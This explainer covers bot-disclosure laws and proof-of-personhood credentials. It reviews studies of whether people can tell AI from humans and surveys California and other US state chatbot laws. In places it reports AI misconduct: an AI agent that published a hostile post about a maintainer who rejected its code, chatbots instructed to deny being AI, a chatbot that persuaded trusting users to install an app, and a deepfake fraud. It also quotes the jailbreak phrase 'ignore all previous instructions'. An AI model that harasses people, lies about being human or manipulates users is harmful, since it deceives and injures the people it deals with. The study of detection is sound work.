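# Bot-disclosure laws and proof of personhood: telling people and AI apart online

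## What has to be told apart online, and why it has become hard

Bot-disclosure laws and proof of personhood are two ways of telling humans and software apart online, now that AI systems can write, speak and act well enough to pass for people. A bot is an account or program whose messages or actions come wholly or mainly from software. Bot-disclosure laws require whoever runs a bot to disclose that it is one. Proof of personhood is any method of showing that an account belongs to a real person, usually in a way that lets a service count each person only once.

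A case from February 2026 shows what people may need to find out about an online account. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, received a proposed code change from an unfamiliar account named MJ Rathbun. He believed the account was an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for someone, and closed the proposal. The account then published a post of about 1,100 words that called him insecure and picked through his personal website. Willison (2026), a programmer, also thought the account was an agent, partly because its profile included a row of crustacean emoji, a running joke among users of OpenClaw, free software for running such agents.

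In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh, the target of the post, estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted alone, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These odds are his own judgement, though he knew the software well. The account was active for 59 hours without a break and published the post eight hours into that stretch. Its long posts also followed one another too quickly for a person to have researched them by hand. But the operator came forward only anonymously, could have sent the agent instructions at any point, and supplied a configuration file that nobody else could verify. Shambaugh had guessed from the start that he was dealing with a machine, but that didn't answer most of his questions.

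### Four questions

Someone who asks "is it a bot?" may mean any of these:

1. Authorship: is this message from a machine?
2. Personhood: is a person behind the account?
3. Uniqueness: does the service count that person only once?
4. Accountability: who answers for what the account does?

Whether a person or a machine wrote something gets the most attention but often matters least. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of an army of AI-run accounts that only repost things real people have written. The campaign is deceptive even though people wrote every word. Conversely, a person may openly stand behind a page that a machine wrote.

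People also mistake humans for machines. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only, opened in January 2026 and made headlines when its members seemed to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. OpenClaw agents wake on a fixed cycle of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at even intervals, while prompting from a person makes the intervals uneven. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, regular enough to look autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li takes as a sign of human influence. A 44-hour shutdown provided a check, because owners then had to log their agents in again by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart,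 87.7% had irregular timing, far above the overall share. The measure is still indirect, since unreliable hosting also produces uneven gaps, and neither the content of the posts nor the owners' profiles matched the timing results. "Human influence" may also mean only that someone told an agent to post at that moment, so the 54.8% figure does not show how many accounts had posts written by people.

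An account can have a person "behind" it in different senses. DiResta's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* distinguishes between agents that act as a person, agents that act on behalf of a person, and agents that act instead of a person, using their own judgement in place of the human's. In one of DiResta's group chats, a member had given an agent access to his WhatsApp, and it replied to a thread for him. When someone asked, it admitted to being a bot, and the moderator removed it even though a real member had put it there. On Moltbook, according to figures from the security firm Wiz that Li cites, roughly 17,000 human accounts ran the claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Each of those agents had a person behind it, but counting the agents that express an opinion would not show how many people hold it.

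Polls, reviews, petitions and public consultations depend on knowing how many different people took part. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many by running many accounts. *CAPTCHA*, by the computer scientists von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, describes an early case of the same trick. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot asked readers to name the best graduate school in computer science, and logged network addresses to stop repeat voting. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted thousands of times, and students at MIT wrote their own the next day. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000.

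In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed why it is so hard to stop one attacker from posing as many participants. Suppose a system knows nothing about its participants except what they send. It can require each account to prove it has some resource, such as computing time, storage or bandwidth, but the requirement must be low enough for the weakest honest participant to meet. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can therefore pass as ρ participants, rounded down. Even this limit holds only if the system tests every account at the same moment. If it tests them in turn, the attacker can reuse the same computing power for each new account and create any number of false identities. Requiring existing accounts to vouch for new ones doesn't prevent this either, because enough false accounts can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority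 to certify identities, the attack is always possible, except under assumptions that no large network meets. The proof concerns computers in peer-to-peer networks, but the reasoning also applies to puzzles for people. If anyone can solve a puzzle in ten seconds, an attacker with a thousand solvers can pass as a thousand people.

The Rathbun affair left the question of accountability unsettled. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses the term "thin identity" for a tie between each action an AI takes and some human principal, much as banking rules tie transactions to identifiable customers. That tie was missing here. Setting up an OpenClaw agent required no identification, and joining Moltbook took only an unverified X account, as The Shamblog pointed out. The operator also said that the agent had switched between models from several providers, so that no one company saw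 everything it did. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe a harder, still hypothetical case, in which an agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If that agent did harm, there would be no responsible person to find, whereas Rathbun's operator was alive and reading the news coverage. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship when it cannot reach the owner.

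### Two directions of proof

A disclosure is a notice telling a person that they are dealing with an AI, and the burden of giving it falls on whoever runs the AI. With proof of personhood, people have to show that they are human. Its most discussed recent form is the personhood credential, a digital credential that lets someone show a service that they are a real person without revealing who they are. The issuer, which checks people and hands out the credentials, aims to give each person only one.

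Disclosure fails when a bot does not identify itself. A label that reads "this is a bot" is usually believable, since few people gain by posing as software (Moltbook was an exception). A missing label is much harder to interpret, because the account may belong to a human or to a bot whose operator chose not to disclose it. The operators with the most to gain from deception have the most reason not to disclose. Von Ahn and colleagues noticed the same weakness in the tag that asks search engines to stay off a web page. It worked because large companies chose to respect it, but it could not stop anyone else.

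A service that treats everyone without a credential as a bot shuts out honest people, including those who have no passport, those whose fingerprints have worn away through manual work, and those who would rather not have a company scan their eyes. DiResta points to India, where failed biometric checks have reportedly kept eligible people from their food rations.

Even when both measures work as intended, they settle different things.

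| Question | What an honest disclosure settles | What a valid personhood credential settles |
|---|---|---|
| Is this message from a machine? | Yes, it is | Nothing: the holder may post machine-written text |
| Is a person behind the account? | Nothing: the operator may be attentive, absent or unknown | A person enrolled, though someone else may be using the credential now |
| Does the service count that person only once? | Nothing | Yes, if the service accepts one issuer and that issuer's checks hold |
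| Who answers for the account? | Only what the notice says about the operator | Nothing: the credential hides who the holder is |

The Rathbun account had more or less disclosed that it was an agent, but Shambaugh still had nobody to complain to. A personhood credential would have shown him that a person was behind the account, but not who. For this reason DiResta, who co-wrote the 2024 credentials paper, also wants delegation, in which a person records permission for an AI agent to act for them and can later withdraw it.

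### Origins

The idea of a test for telling machine from human goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and must say which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place, and expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. The game already shows the problem with disclosure, because the woman can say that she is the woman and the man can say the same. Around 2000, computers began to do the judging. The search engine AltaVista used distorted characters to stop bots from registering web pages automatically, and von Ahn and colleagues introduced the CAPTCHA, a program that sets and marks tests that most humans can pass and current programs cannot.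 The limit to current programs was important, since they acknowledged that many AI researchers expected every hard problem in the field to be solved eventually. In 2018, the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1001*, which forbids certain deceptive uses of undisclosed bots to sell things or influence votes. In 2024, Adler and colleagues brought together research on anonymous credentials, which dates from the 1980s, and "proof of personhood", a phrase from blockchain communities that wanted one vote per human.

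### Two trends since 2024

Adler and colleagues based their argument on two trends. The first, indistinguishability, is that AI produces content that reads as human, faces and voices that look and sound human, and behaviour on websites that resembles a person's. The second, scalability, is that each level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper and anyone can download open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters and have little control over how people use them. Online deception used to need human labour, which limited its quantity and quality.

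Behaviour has probably changed most since then. In August 2024 an AI that moved around the web like an ordinary user was still largely a forecast, and the paper predicted that anomaly detectors would catch such agents at first. By February 2026 the software behind Rathbun had reached hundreds of thousands of personal computers, according to The Shamblog. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that passes every challenge in one widely used CAPTCHA, with no more attempts than a person needs, and a conversation test in which judges mistook an AI for the human 73% of the time. Faces and voices have also become unreliable. DiResta recounts how an employee of the engineering firm Arup wired about $25.5 million to criminals after a video conference in which the finance chief and several colleagues were all AI-made likenesses. Porcelli also cites researchers who classified roughly 35%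 of newly published websites in mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. That figure depends on the classifier's accuracy, and it combines pages written entirely by software with pages that a person wrote with AI help.

Scale is easier to measure, but the usual figures cover only web traffic. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) put automated traffic at more than 53% of all web traffic in 2025, up from 51% a year earlier, and human traffic at 47%. Figures for December 2025 from the network company Cloudflare, quoted by Porcelli, also put humans at 47% of requests for web pages on its network. Both companies sell defences against bots. Shares of requests don't show how many users are human, because one crawler can fetch more pages in an hour than a person reads in a year. The automated share also includes harmless bots, which have become harder to tell from malicious ones. Help Net Security's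 *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* describes AI agents as a third category beside good and bad bots, since legitimate and malicious automation now use the same channels and workflows. Accounts are a better guide to uniqueness than traffic. Meta estimates, in figures Porcelli cites, that duplicates make up roughly a tenth of the accounts active each month and false accounts another 4%. The company has an interest in low numbers, because advertisers pay to reach real people.

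Adler and colleagues review the defences that services already had, most of which are vulnerable to one trend or the other. CAPTCHAs and other checks on behaviour weaken as AI improves. Subscription fees hit poorer users hardest and do not deter profitable fraud. Detectors of AI-written content can make mistakes, and they miss accounts that only repost. A selfie with a driving licence reveals who the visitor is, which is more than most services need to know, and AI can fake the picture. Phone numbers and e-mail addresses are too easy to collect in bulk.

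Personhood credentials are meant to hold up because they rely on AI being unable to pass for a person offline or break sound cryptography, which was the paper's assessment of AI in 2024. Writing or talking better doesn't help a machine do either. The drawback is that somebody has to check each person at the start and keep track of who has already enrolled. This is the role of the central authority in Douceur's proof, and designs differ on whether it should be filled by a state, a company or a circle of acquaintances.

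## How well people recognise an AI in conversation

In short text chats, people mostly can't recognise an AI that has been told how to behave, which makes labels and credentials more important. The best evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI on a split screen. Both tried to seem human, and after at most five minutes the interrogator had to pick the person. Undergraduates and paid online participants played 1,023 games.

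Some of the models received a "persona prompt" to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With that prompt, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%. With only a basic instruction to seem human, the figures were 36% and 38%. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of games, so they could spot a weak imitation. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can act human but are worse at working out how. That weakness offers little protection, since an operator who wants to deceive people only has to write the prompt once.

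Interrogators had to choose which of two chat partners was human, so one who noticed no difference would pick the machine half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time and the real person only 27%, so they did notice a difference but misread it as a sign that the machine was human. Jones and Bergen attribute this to interrogators comparing each chat with their own idea of how people write, which a model can fit better than an actual person does. They add that the human players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played a slangy 19-year-old.

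People did better in an earlier, different game. In *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a single partner and guessed whether it was a person or a bot. They were right in 60% of games against a bot and 73% of games against a person. But with only one partner, a player can lean towards one answer, and someone who always guessed "human" would identify every person but no bots. It is more useful to compare how often players took each kind of partner for a human, which was 40% for bots and 73% for people. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found a smaller gap, with the best version of GPT-4 passing as human in 49.7% of games and real people in 66%. In both 2023 studies, people passed as human more often than bots did, but the later experiment found the reverse.

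*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that models have passed only a very simple version of the test, in which people perform badly. This is a good objection to treating the result as proof of human-like thought, but it doesn't help someone judging a stranger's messages, whose problem is that people perform badly in short, simple chats. Using a language with fewer speakers may not help either. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges of 36 games in Finnish got 17 final verdicts right and 16 wrong, and were undecided in three.

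### Imitating someone the judge knows

Friends have more information than strangers for spotting an imitation of someone they know. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested friends with a "Personal Imitation Game". They built an imitation of their lead author using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. Twenty friends who had known him for two to thirteen years then played without knowing that an AI was involved.

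In one round, each interrogator was a friend who chatted with the AI and with another friend pretending to be the author, then had to say which was the author. Seven of ten chose the AI. In another round, interrogators had to choose between the AI and the author himself, and 13 of 20 correctly chose the author.

The samples are too small to show either that the AI imitates the man better than his friends do or that it doesn't imitate him well enough to replace him. Wellyanto and colleagues offer this ordering only as a hypothesis. Ten tosses of a fair coin produce a split of 7 to 3 or wider about 34% of the time, and twenty tosses produce a split of 13 to 7 or wider about 26% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the second result runs from 43% to 82%, so the friends may have been guessing or may have been quite good. If their true success rate was 65%, the experiment would have needed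 about 90 rounds, rather than 20, for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from guesswork.

The rules probably made the friends' task harder. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and could not ask about private memories, the first thing a suspicious friend would try. The author also had to keep two chats going at once. But the model was already old, and a newer one might have imitated him better. Recognising a friend from text was hard even without an AI. When groups of three friends played among themselves, interrogators picked the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds.

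### Voice and video

Most studies of cloned voices find that listeners are right between 60% and 80% of the time, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran the largest recent test, an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech systems alongside real recordings. They compared the results with a similar game from 2021:

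| Type of clip | Correct in 2021 | Correct in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic speech | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real speech | 72.7% | 64.1% |

Müller and Choong interpret this as growing distrust of real speech, and think listeners hear the flaws in fakes as well as before. That is probably only part of the explanation, because greater suspicion alone would have led listeners to catch more fakes too. Their score on fakes didn't rise, so they must also have become worse at telling real speech from fake, most likely because the fakes have improved. Commercial voices, which anyone can buy, were the hardest to spot, at 61.3%.

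A cloned voice can also pass for a particular person. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a test with clones of more than 200 speakers. Listeners thought the clone and the original were the same person about 80% of the time, but correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

Most voice tests use short clips without context, as *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out. Hearing a whole conversation doesn't seem to make an AI much easier to recognise. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged recorded spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time.

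Live video is the one format in which people seem to do well. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, put 200 people into video calls with AI avatars without warning them. Afterwards, 80.5% said that they had realised within ten seconds, and only 1% that they never had. These figures probably overstate how well people do. Participants were asked how long they took to realise that their partner was an AI, which told them that it was one. Nobody in the study spoke to a real person, so it could not measure how often people mistake a human for an AI. The avatars were also slow, taking 3.8 seconds on average to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second for people talking face to face. They were also strangers to the participants, whereas the employee in the Arup fraud had seen likenesses of colleagues.

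### Which cues still help

In text, people rely mostly on style and small talk. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's 2026 experiment made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the way the other party wrote, such as a typo or a casual phrase. An operator can fake all of this with a line or two of instructions. Jannai and colleagues had already seen the effect in 2023, when they told some of their bots to misspell words and use slang:

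| What happened in the chat | How often players recognised the bot |
|---|---|
| All games against a bot | 60% |
| Player raised a geopolitical conflict | 68% |
| Player asked for something an AI usually refuses | 64.9% |
| Player brought up social media trends | 55.4% |
| Player commented on spelling | 54.7% |
| Bot was vulgar | 52.1% |

Players who looked for typos were worse than average at telling bots from people, and bots were most often mistaken for people when they were rude. Partners also recognised rude human players as human 86.7% of the time, compared with 69.2% for overly polite ones.

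In the 2026 experiment, interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model drop its role. Few of them tried either, and those who did may have been better judges. Interrogators also tended to be right when they relied on how directly someone answered questions, or on a gap in someone's knowledge that no AI would have. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models are trained on so many descriptions of both.

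The author's friends noticed other things: the AI overdid his habits, repeating "Yo bruh" and the same pairs of emoji although it had been told not to repeat messages, summed up the conversation unasked, and ignored an insult he would have answered. One interrogator recognised him because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange but missed the reference. Shared history is probably the hardest of these cues to fake, but it doesn't help with a stranger, and an AI with access to someone's messages may find some of it there.

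In Barrington and colleagues' video calls, people most often named unnatural movement, tone of voice and facial expression as cues. Listeners may hear more than they realise. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark suspicious passages in recordings. The participants did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, but their ratings of qualities such as how mechanical or expressive a voice sounded differed between real and synthetic speech.

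### Practice and training

Experience helps people recognise an AI only a little at best. In 2023, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or who had played more games, were better at spotting AI. In their 2026 experiment, neither knowledge of the models nor regular use of chatbots made a consistent difference. The number of games played mattered for the online participants but not for the students.

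With voices, Müller and Choong measured 67% accuracy over a player's first five clips and 71% among those who had played more than fifteen. Accuracy stopped improving after about twenty. Some of the gain may come from weaker players giving up, since only 136 of the 1,768 reached round 50. Players also learned the right answer after every clip, which doesn't happen on a real phone call. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes another experiment in which hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved scores only slightly. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* reports that some training sessions have helped, but a background in computing has not. An organisation that trains its staff to recognise AI voices should therefore expect a gain of a few percentage points, and would still need another way to verify a caller.

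### Longer relationships and lowered guard

There is little sign so far that people recognise an AI more easily in conversations longer than five minutes. Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 15-minute chats, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators exchanged nearly three times as many messages and still picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell AI-written group discussions from real ones and found that the length of a discussion had no significant overall effect.

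In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week and let them believe that both were people. One was an AI, with software that added typos and delays and kept it offline overnight. The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human partner, and 46% followed its suggestion to install an app, compared with 18% for the human. Some briefly doubted that the AI was a person, usually because it seemed to know so much. The sample is small, and the human partners were university employees chatting as part of their work, so they may not have been very warm.

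*Identity from the Outside* (2026) found no published study in which judges dealt with an imitation of a particular person over weeks or months, so the claim that people would do better in a longer relationship is untested beyond a week. The paper notes that long-term users of AI companions often complain about lapses in memory and continuity, and such lapses may eventually expose an imitation.

Experiments may also overstate how well people recognise an AI, because players know that there is something to detect. The friends in the Personal Imitation Game were watching for a human impostor but not for an AI. When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it, and the question may have prompted some of those answers. People who are not looking for anything would probably notice less, at least in text. In the video calls,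 most people said they noticed without any warning, so people can spot an obvious enough flaw even when they aren't suspicious.

Watching for AI also leads people to mistake humans for it. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), between 61% and 66% of participants in online group discussions believed afterwards that one of the others had been an AI. The share was 61% even in groups with no AI, so the belief was almost unrelated to whether one was present.

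People also mistake humans for AI outside the laboratory. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examined 75,777 chats on an Indian crisis helpline staffed by human counsellors. The share of chats in which a client suspected an AI rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Some clients may have been reacting to the automated messages that open many chats, but suspicion also followed unanswered questions, repetitive or impersonal replies and long waits, all of which are common when a counsellor is handling several people at once.

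Most counsellors responded by assuring the client that they were human, and a little over half of those clients became less suspicious. The counsellors were telling the truth, but an AI can make the same claim. In 19% of the games in Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiment, interrogators asked whether the other party was human. Gressel and colleagues found that a one-sentence instruction was enough to make commercial models deny being an AI.

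## Deciding whether a bot must identify itself under United States law

An AI can deny being one, and the person asking usually can't tell that it's lying. Several American states have therefore made it unlawful for bots to pose as people in certain settings. The rules differ from state to state and depend on what the bot does. California's law, SB 1001, was the first. Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced it after the 2016 elections, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. The law firm Perkins Coie says the law's history suggests that legislators were concerned about deceptive bots in commerce and politics.

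### What SB 1001 forbids

Running an undisclosed bot is not enough to break this law. Under the text that the California Legislature passed, all five of these conditions must hold:

1. Someone uses a bot, which here means an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person".
2. The bot communicates or interacts online with a person in California.
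3. Whoever uses it intends to mislead that person about its artificial identity.
4. The purpose is to deceive the person, knowingly, about the content of the communication.
5. The aim is to encourage a purchase or sale in a commercial transaction, or to influence a vote in an election.

An operator who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under SB 1001, even if everything the bot writes is false, though laws against fraud and false advertising still apply. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with.

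The fourth condition makes the law much narrower than it first looks. Read literally, the law lets an operator pass a bot off as human while telling the truth about everything else, because the operator has not deceived anyone about the content. A prosecutor could argue that the speaker's identity is part of the content, but then the fourth condition would add nothing to the third, and courts usually avoid readings that leave words in a law without effect. Both conditions also depend on the operator's intent, which outsiders can rarely see.

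SB 1001's definition of a bot also leaves gaps. An account falls outside it if a human writes a fair share of the posts. The law defines "person" to include corporations, so a company could argue that its chatbot's messages are "the result of a person", namely the company. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would exempt most commercial bots. A voice bot on an ordinary phone line is probably not "online", but a separate California rule applies to automatically dialled calls. Under that rule, a live person must introduce any recorded message and say so if the recorded voice is artificial.

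Perkins Coie points out that a company often can't know whether the person it is writing to is in California. The simplest way to comply is to disclose to everyone.

### The ten-million-visitor threshold

SB 1001's prohibition applies to bots used "online", which the law defines as on any public-facing website or app, so it covers a bot on even a small shop's website. The law separately defines an "online platform" as a public-facing website or app with at least ten million unique monthly visitors or users in the United States for most of the past year. That term matters only in a clause confirming that the law puts no duty on companies that provide services to such platforms, such as web hosts.

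The law's definition of "online platform" is probably left over from an earlier draft. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018) describes a March 2018 version that would have required platforms to let users report undisclosed bots, respond quickly and send regular reports to the state's Attorney General. Legislators dropped those duties but kept the definition, which still causes confusion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a bill to amend the law, summarises the existing definition of a bot as an account "on an online platform", although those words are not in the definition that passed.

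### Three cases

Suppose a shoe shop's website has a chat assistant called Emma, with a photograph of a woman and no label. Emma is there to sell shoes and probably counts as a bot under SB 1001, although a chat window is not obviously an "account". If Emma only gives correct prices and sizes, the shop is probably not breaking the law, even if the owner hopes that customers will take Emma for a human. If Emma tells a customer that she wore the same pair at her wedding, and the owner set it up to make such claims, all five conditions probably hold. Labelling the chat window "AI assistant" would protect the shop in either case.

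Suppose a campaign runs an account that poses as a local nurse. In replies to voters' posts, the account says the rival candidate closed a hospital, which the campaign knows is false. Without a label, this is the clearest violation of the three. But small changes to the facts could take it outside the law. If staff write many of the replies themselves, the account may not be a bot. If the rival really did close the hospital, only the nurse is invented, and the fourth condition is in doubt. If the account attacks a bill in the legislature instead of a candidate, no election is involved and SB 1001 doesn't apply. The law would also be hard to apply to the AI-run accounts in Adler and colleagues' example, which only repost what real people have written.

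The last case is a companion app whose chatbot claims to be a real woman living in Fresno, because the company wants the user to keep talking. SB 1001 does not apply as long as the chatbot isn't trying to sell anything or win a vote, however attached the user becomes. It does apply if the chatbot asks the user to buy a subscription so that "she" can afford to keep writing.

### California's attempt at a general rule

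A bill by Assemblymember Lori Wilson would have covered all three cases. The California Legislature's *AB 410* (2025), as amended that April, dropped the conditions about intent, sales and votes. It applied to any automated account or application that "a reasonable person could believe is a human being", if substantially all of its output came from generative AI or from something other than a human. "Human being" replaced "person", which would have closed the loophole for corporations. Anyone using such a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it

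- disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with someone,
- answered truthfully if asked whether it was a bot, and
- did not try to mislead people about its identity.

To support the duty to answer truthfully, the Assembly committee cited a customer service bot from Bland AI. The magazine WIRED easily got the bot to claim it was human in a mock call from a dermatology office. With the agreement of the bill's author, the committee also narrowed the bill to exclude bots under human oversight and obvious non-humans, such as cartoon characters in video games.

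AB 410 passed the Assembly and cleared its Senate policy hearings. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that senators then voted 7–0 on 18 August 2025 to place it on the suspense file, where the Appropriations Committee keeps bills that would cost the state money until it decides which may proceed. On 29 August the committee held the bill, which stopped it without a vote of the full Senate and left SB 1001 unchanged.

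### Companion chatbots and customer service

California has instead added rules for particular kinds of bot. SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and are capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. Customer service bots, certain video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants are exempt.

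California's *SB 243* requires the operator of a companion chatbot to give a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human. Nobody has to prove what the operator intended. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

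The three unlabelled bots fare differently under each measure:

| Bot | SB 1001 | AB 410 (not enacted) | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma, truthful about the shoes | Probably lawful | Must disclose | Exempt |
| The false nurse, lying about a candidate | Unlawful | Must disclose | Not covered, unless it can sustain a relationship |
| The companion who claims to live in Fresno | Lawful if it sells nothing | Must disclose | Must disclose |

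Governor Newsom signed two more laws in September 2026. One of them, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), replaces SB 243's rules for minors with a longer list of duties, most of which start on 1 July 2027. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the package also limits chatbot sessions. SB 243's rules for minors applied only when an operator knew that a user was a minor. Under Adam's Law, an operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong expect apps to rely mostly on an age signal from the phone's operating system. In a web browser, operators will need another method, and the Attorney General's proposed rules do not accept a user's own statement of age, so many users will have to prove their age.

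The other new law, AB 1609, applies to Emma if the shop is big enough, while a small shoe shop still has only SB 1001 to consider. From 1 January 2027, businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must disclose when a customer is dealing with a chatbot, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check-In*. They must also make a good-faith effort to connect customers to a human within 15 minutes of being asked, or else book an appointment. The version that the Assembly passed in May also banned companies from representing an AI as a human being, according to Assemblymember Zbur's office (2026). PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $5,000 per violation.

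### When other states require a notice

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. The bills that have passed differ most in what triggers the duty to disclose.

Utah's general consumer rule, passed in 2024 and narrowed in 2025, requires a business to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks. Members of licensed professions must disclose this without being asked in high-risk interactions, such as those involving health data or advice on important personal decisions. A duty to answer is easy to meet, but it helps only people who already suspect they are dealing with AI. In most of Jones and Bergen's games, the interrogator never asked, despite knowing that one of the two partners was a machine.

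Maine's 2025 law uses a reasonable-person test. It requires a clear notice on chatbots used in trade and commerce if a reasonable consumer could otherwise believe they were dealing with a human. Unlike SB 1001, it applies even without deception about the goods, so an unlabelled Emma would probably be unlawful in Maine. Bots that nobody would mistake for a person don't need a notice, but operators have to predict how people will react. As bots get better at imitating people, more of them will need a notice under the same wording.

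Most of the new companion-bot laws require a notice every time instead of applying a reasonable-person test. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve states with such laws require providers to disclose that users are communicating with an AI, although California's general notice depends on the reasonable-person test. Laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

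The twelve laws cover different products. Most apply to bots that seem human and can sustain a relationship, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation. All except Hawaii's exempt chatbots used for business or other narrow purposes. Washington's law is the strictest about lying because it requires providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human, while several other states require this only for minors. The companion in Fresno would break Washington's rule even with a label at the top of the screen, though a label is always a defence under SB 1001.

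Colorado's law covers AI systems open to the public that mainly simulate human conversation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). An earlier text from April, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), would have required a notice at the start of a user's first conversation each day, followed by either a permanent label or a reminder at least every three hours. Users would also have received a truthful answer whenever they asked. The enacted law still requires both repeated notices and notices in response to questions, according to the final fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026). The April text exempted customer service and shopping assistants, so Emma would have needed no label under it.

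### What a missing notice can cost

SB 1001 contains no penalty of its own. Perkins Coie's reading is that private individuals can't sue under it, but that the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under California's Unfair Competition Law. AB 410 would have let the Attorney General and local prosecutors seek $1,000 per violation or a court order. Later laws vary widely:

| Law | Trigger | Repetition | Penalty |
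|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | Intent to deceive, for a sale or a vote | None | Up to $2,500 per violation, under another law |
| Maine, trade and commerce | A reasonable consumer could be misled | None | Remedies for unfair trade practices |
| Utah, consumer transactions | A clear question, or a high-risk professional service | Whenever someone asks | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| California SB 243 | A reasonable person would be misled | Every three hours for known minors, until Adam's Law replaces the rule | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
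| New York, companions | Always | At the start, then every three hours | Up to $15,000 per day |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Always | Repeatedly, and whenever someone asks | Up to $20,000 per violation |

An operator's total penalty depends on both the amount per violation and how violations are counted. Colorado's April text set a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counted each unlawful output separately, so an operator whose bot produced 40 such outputs could have owed $200,000.

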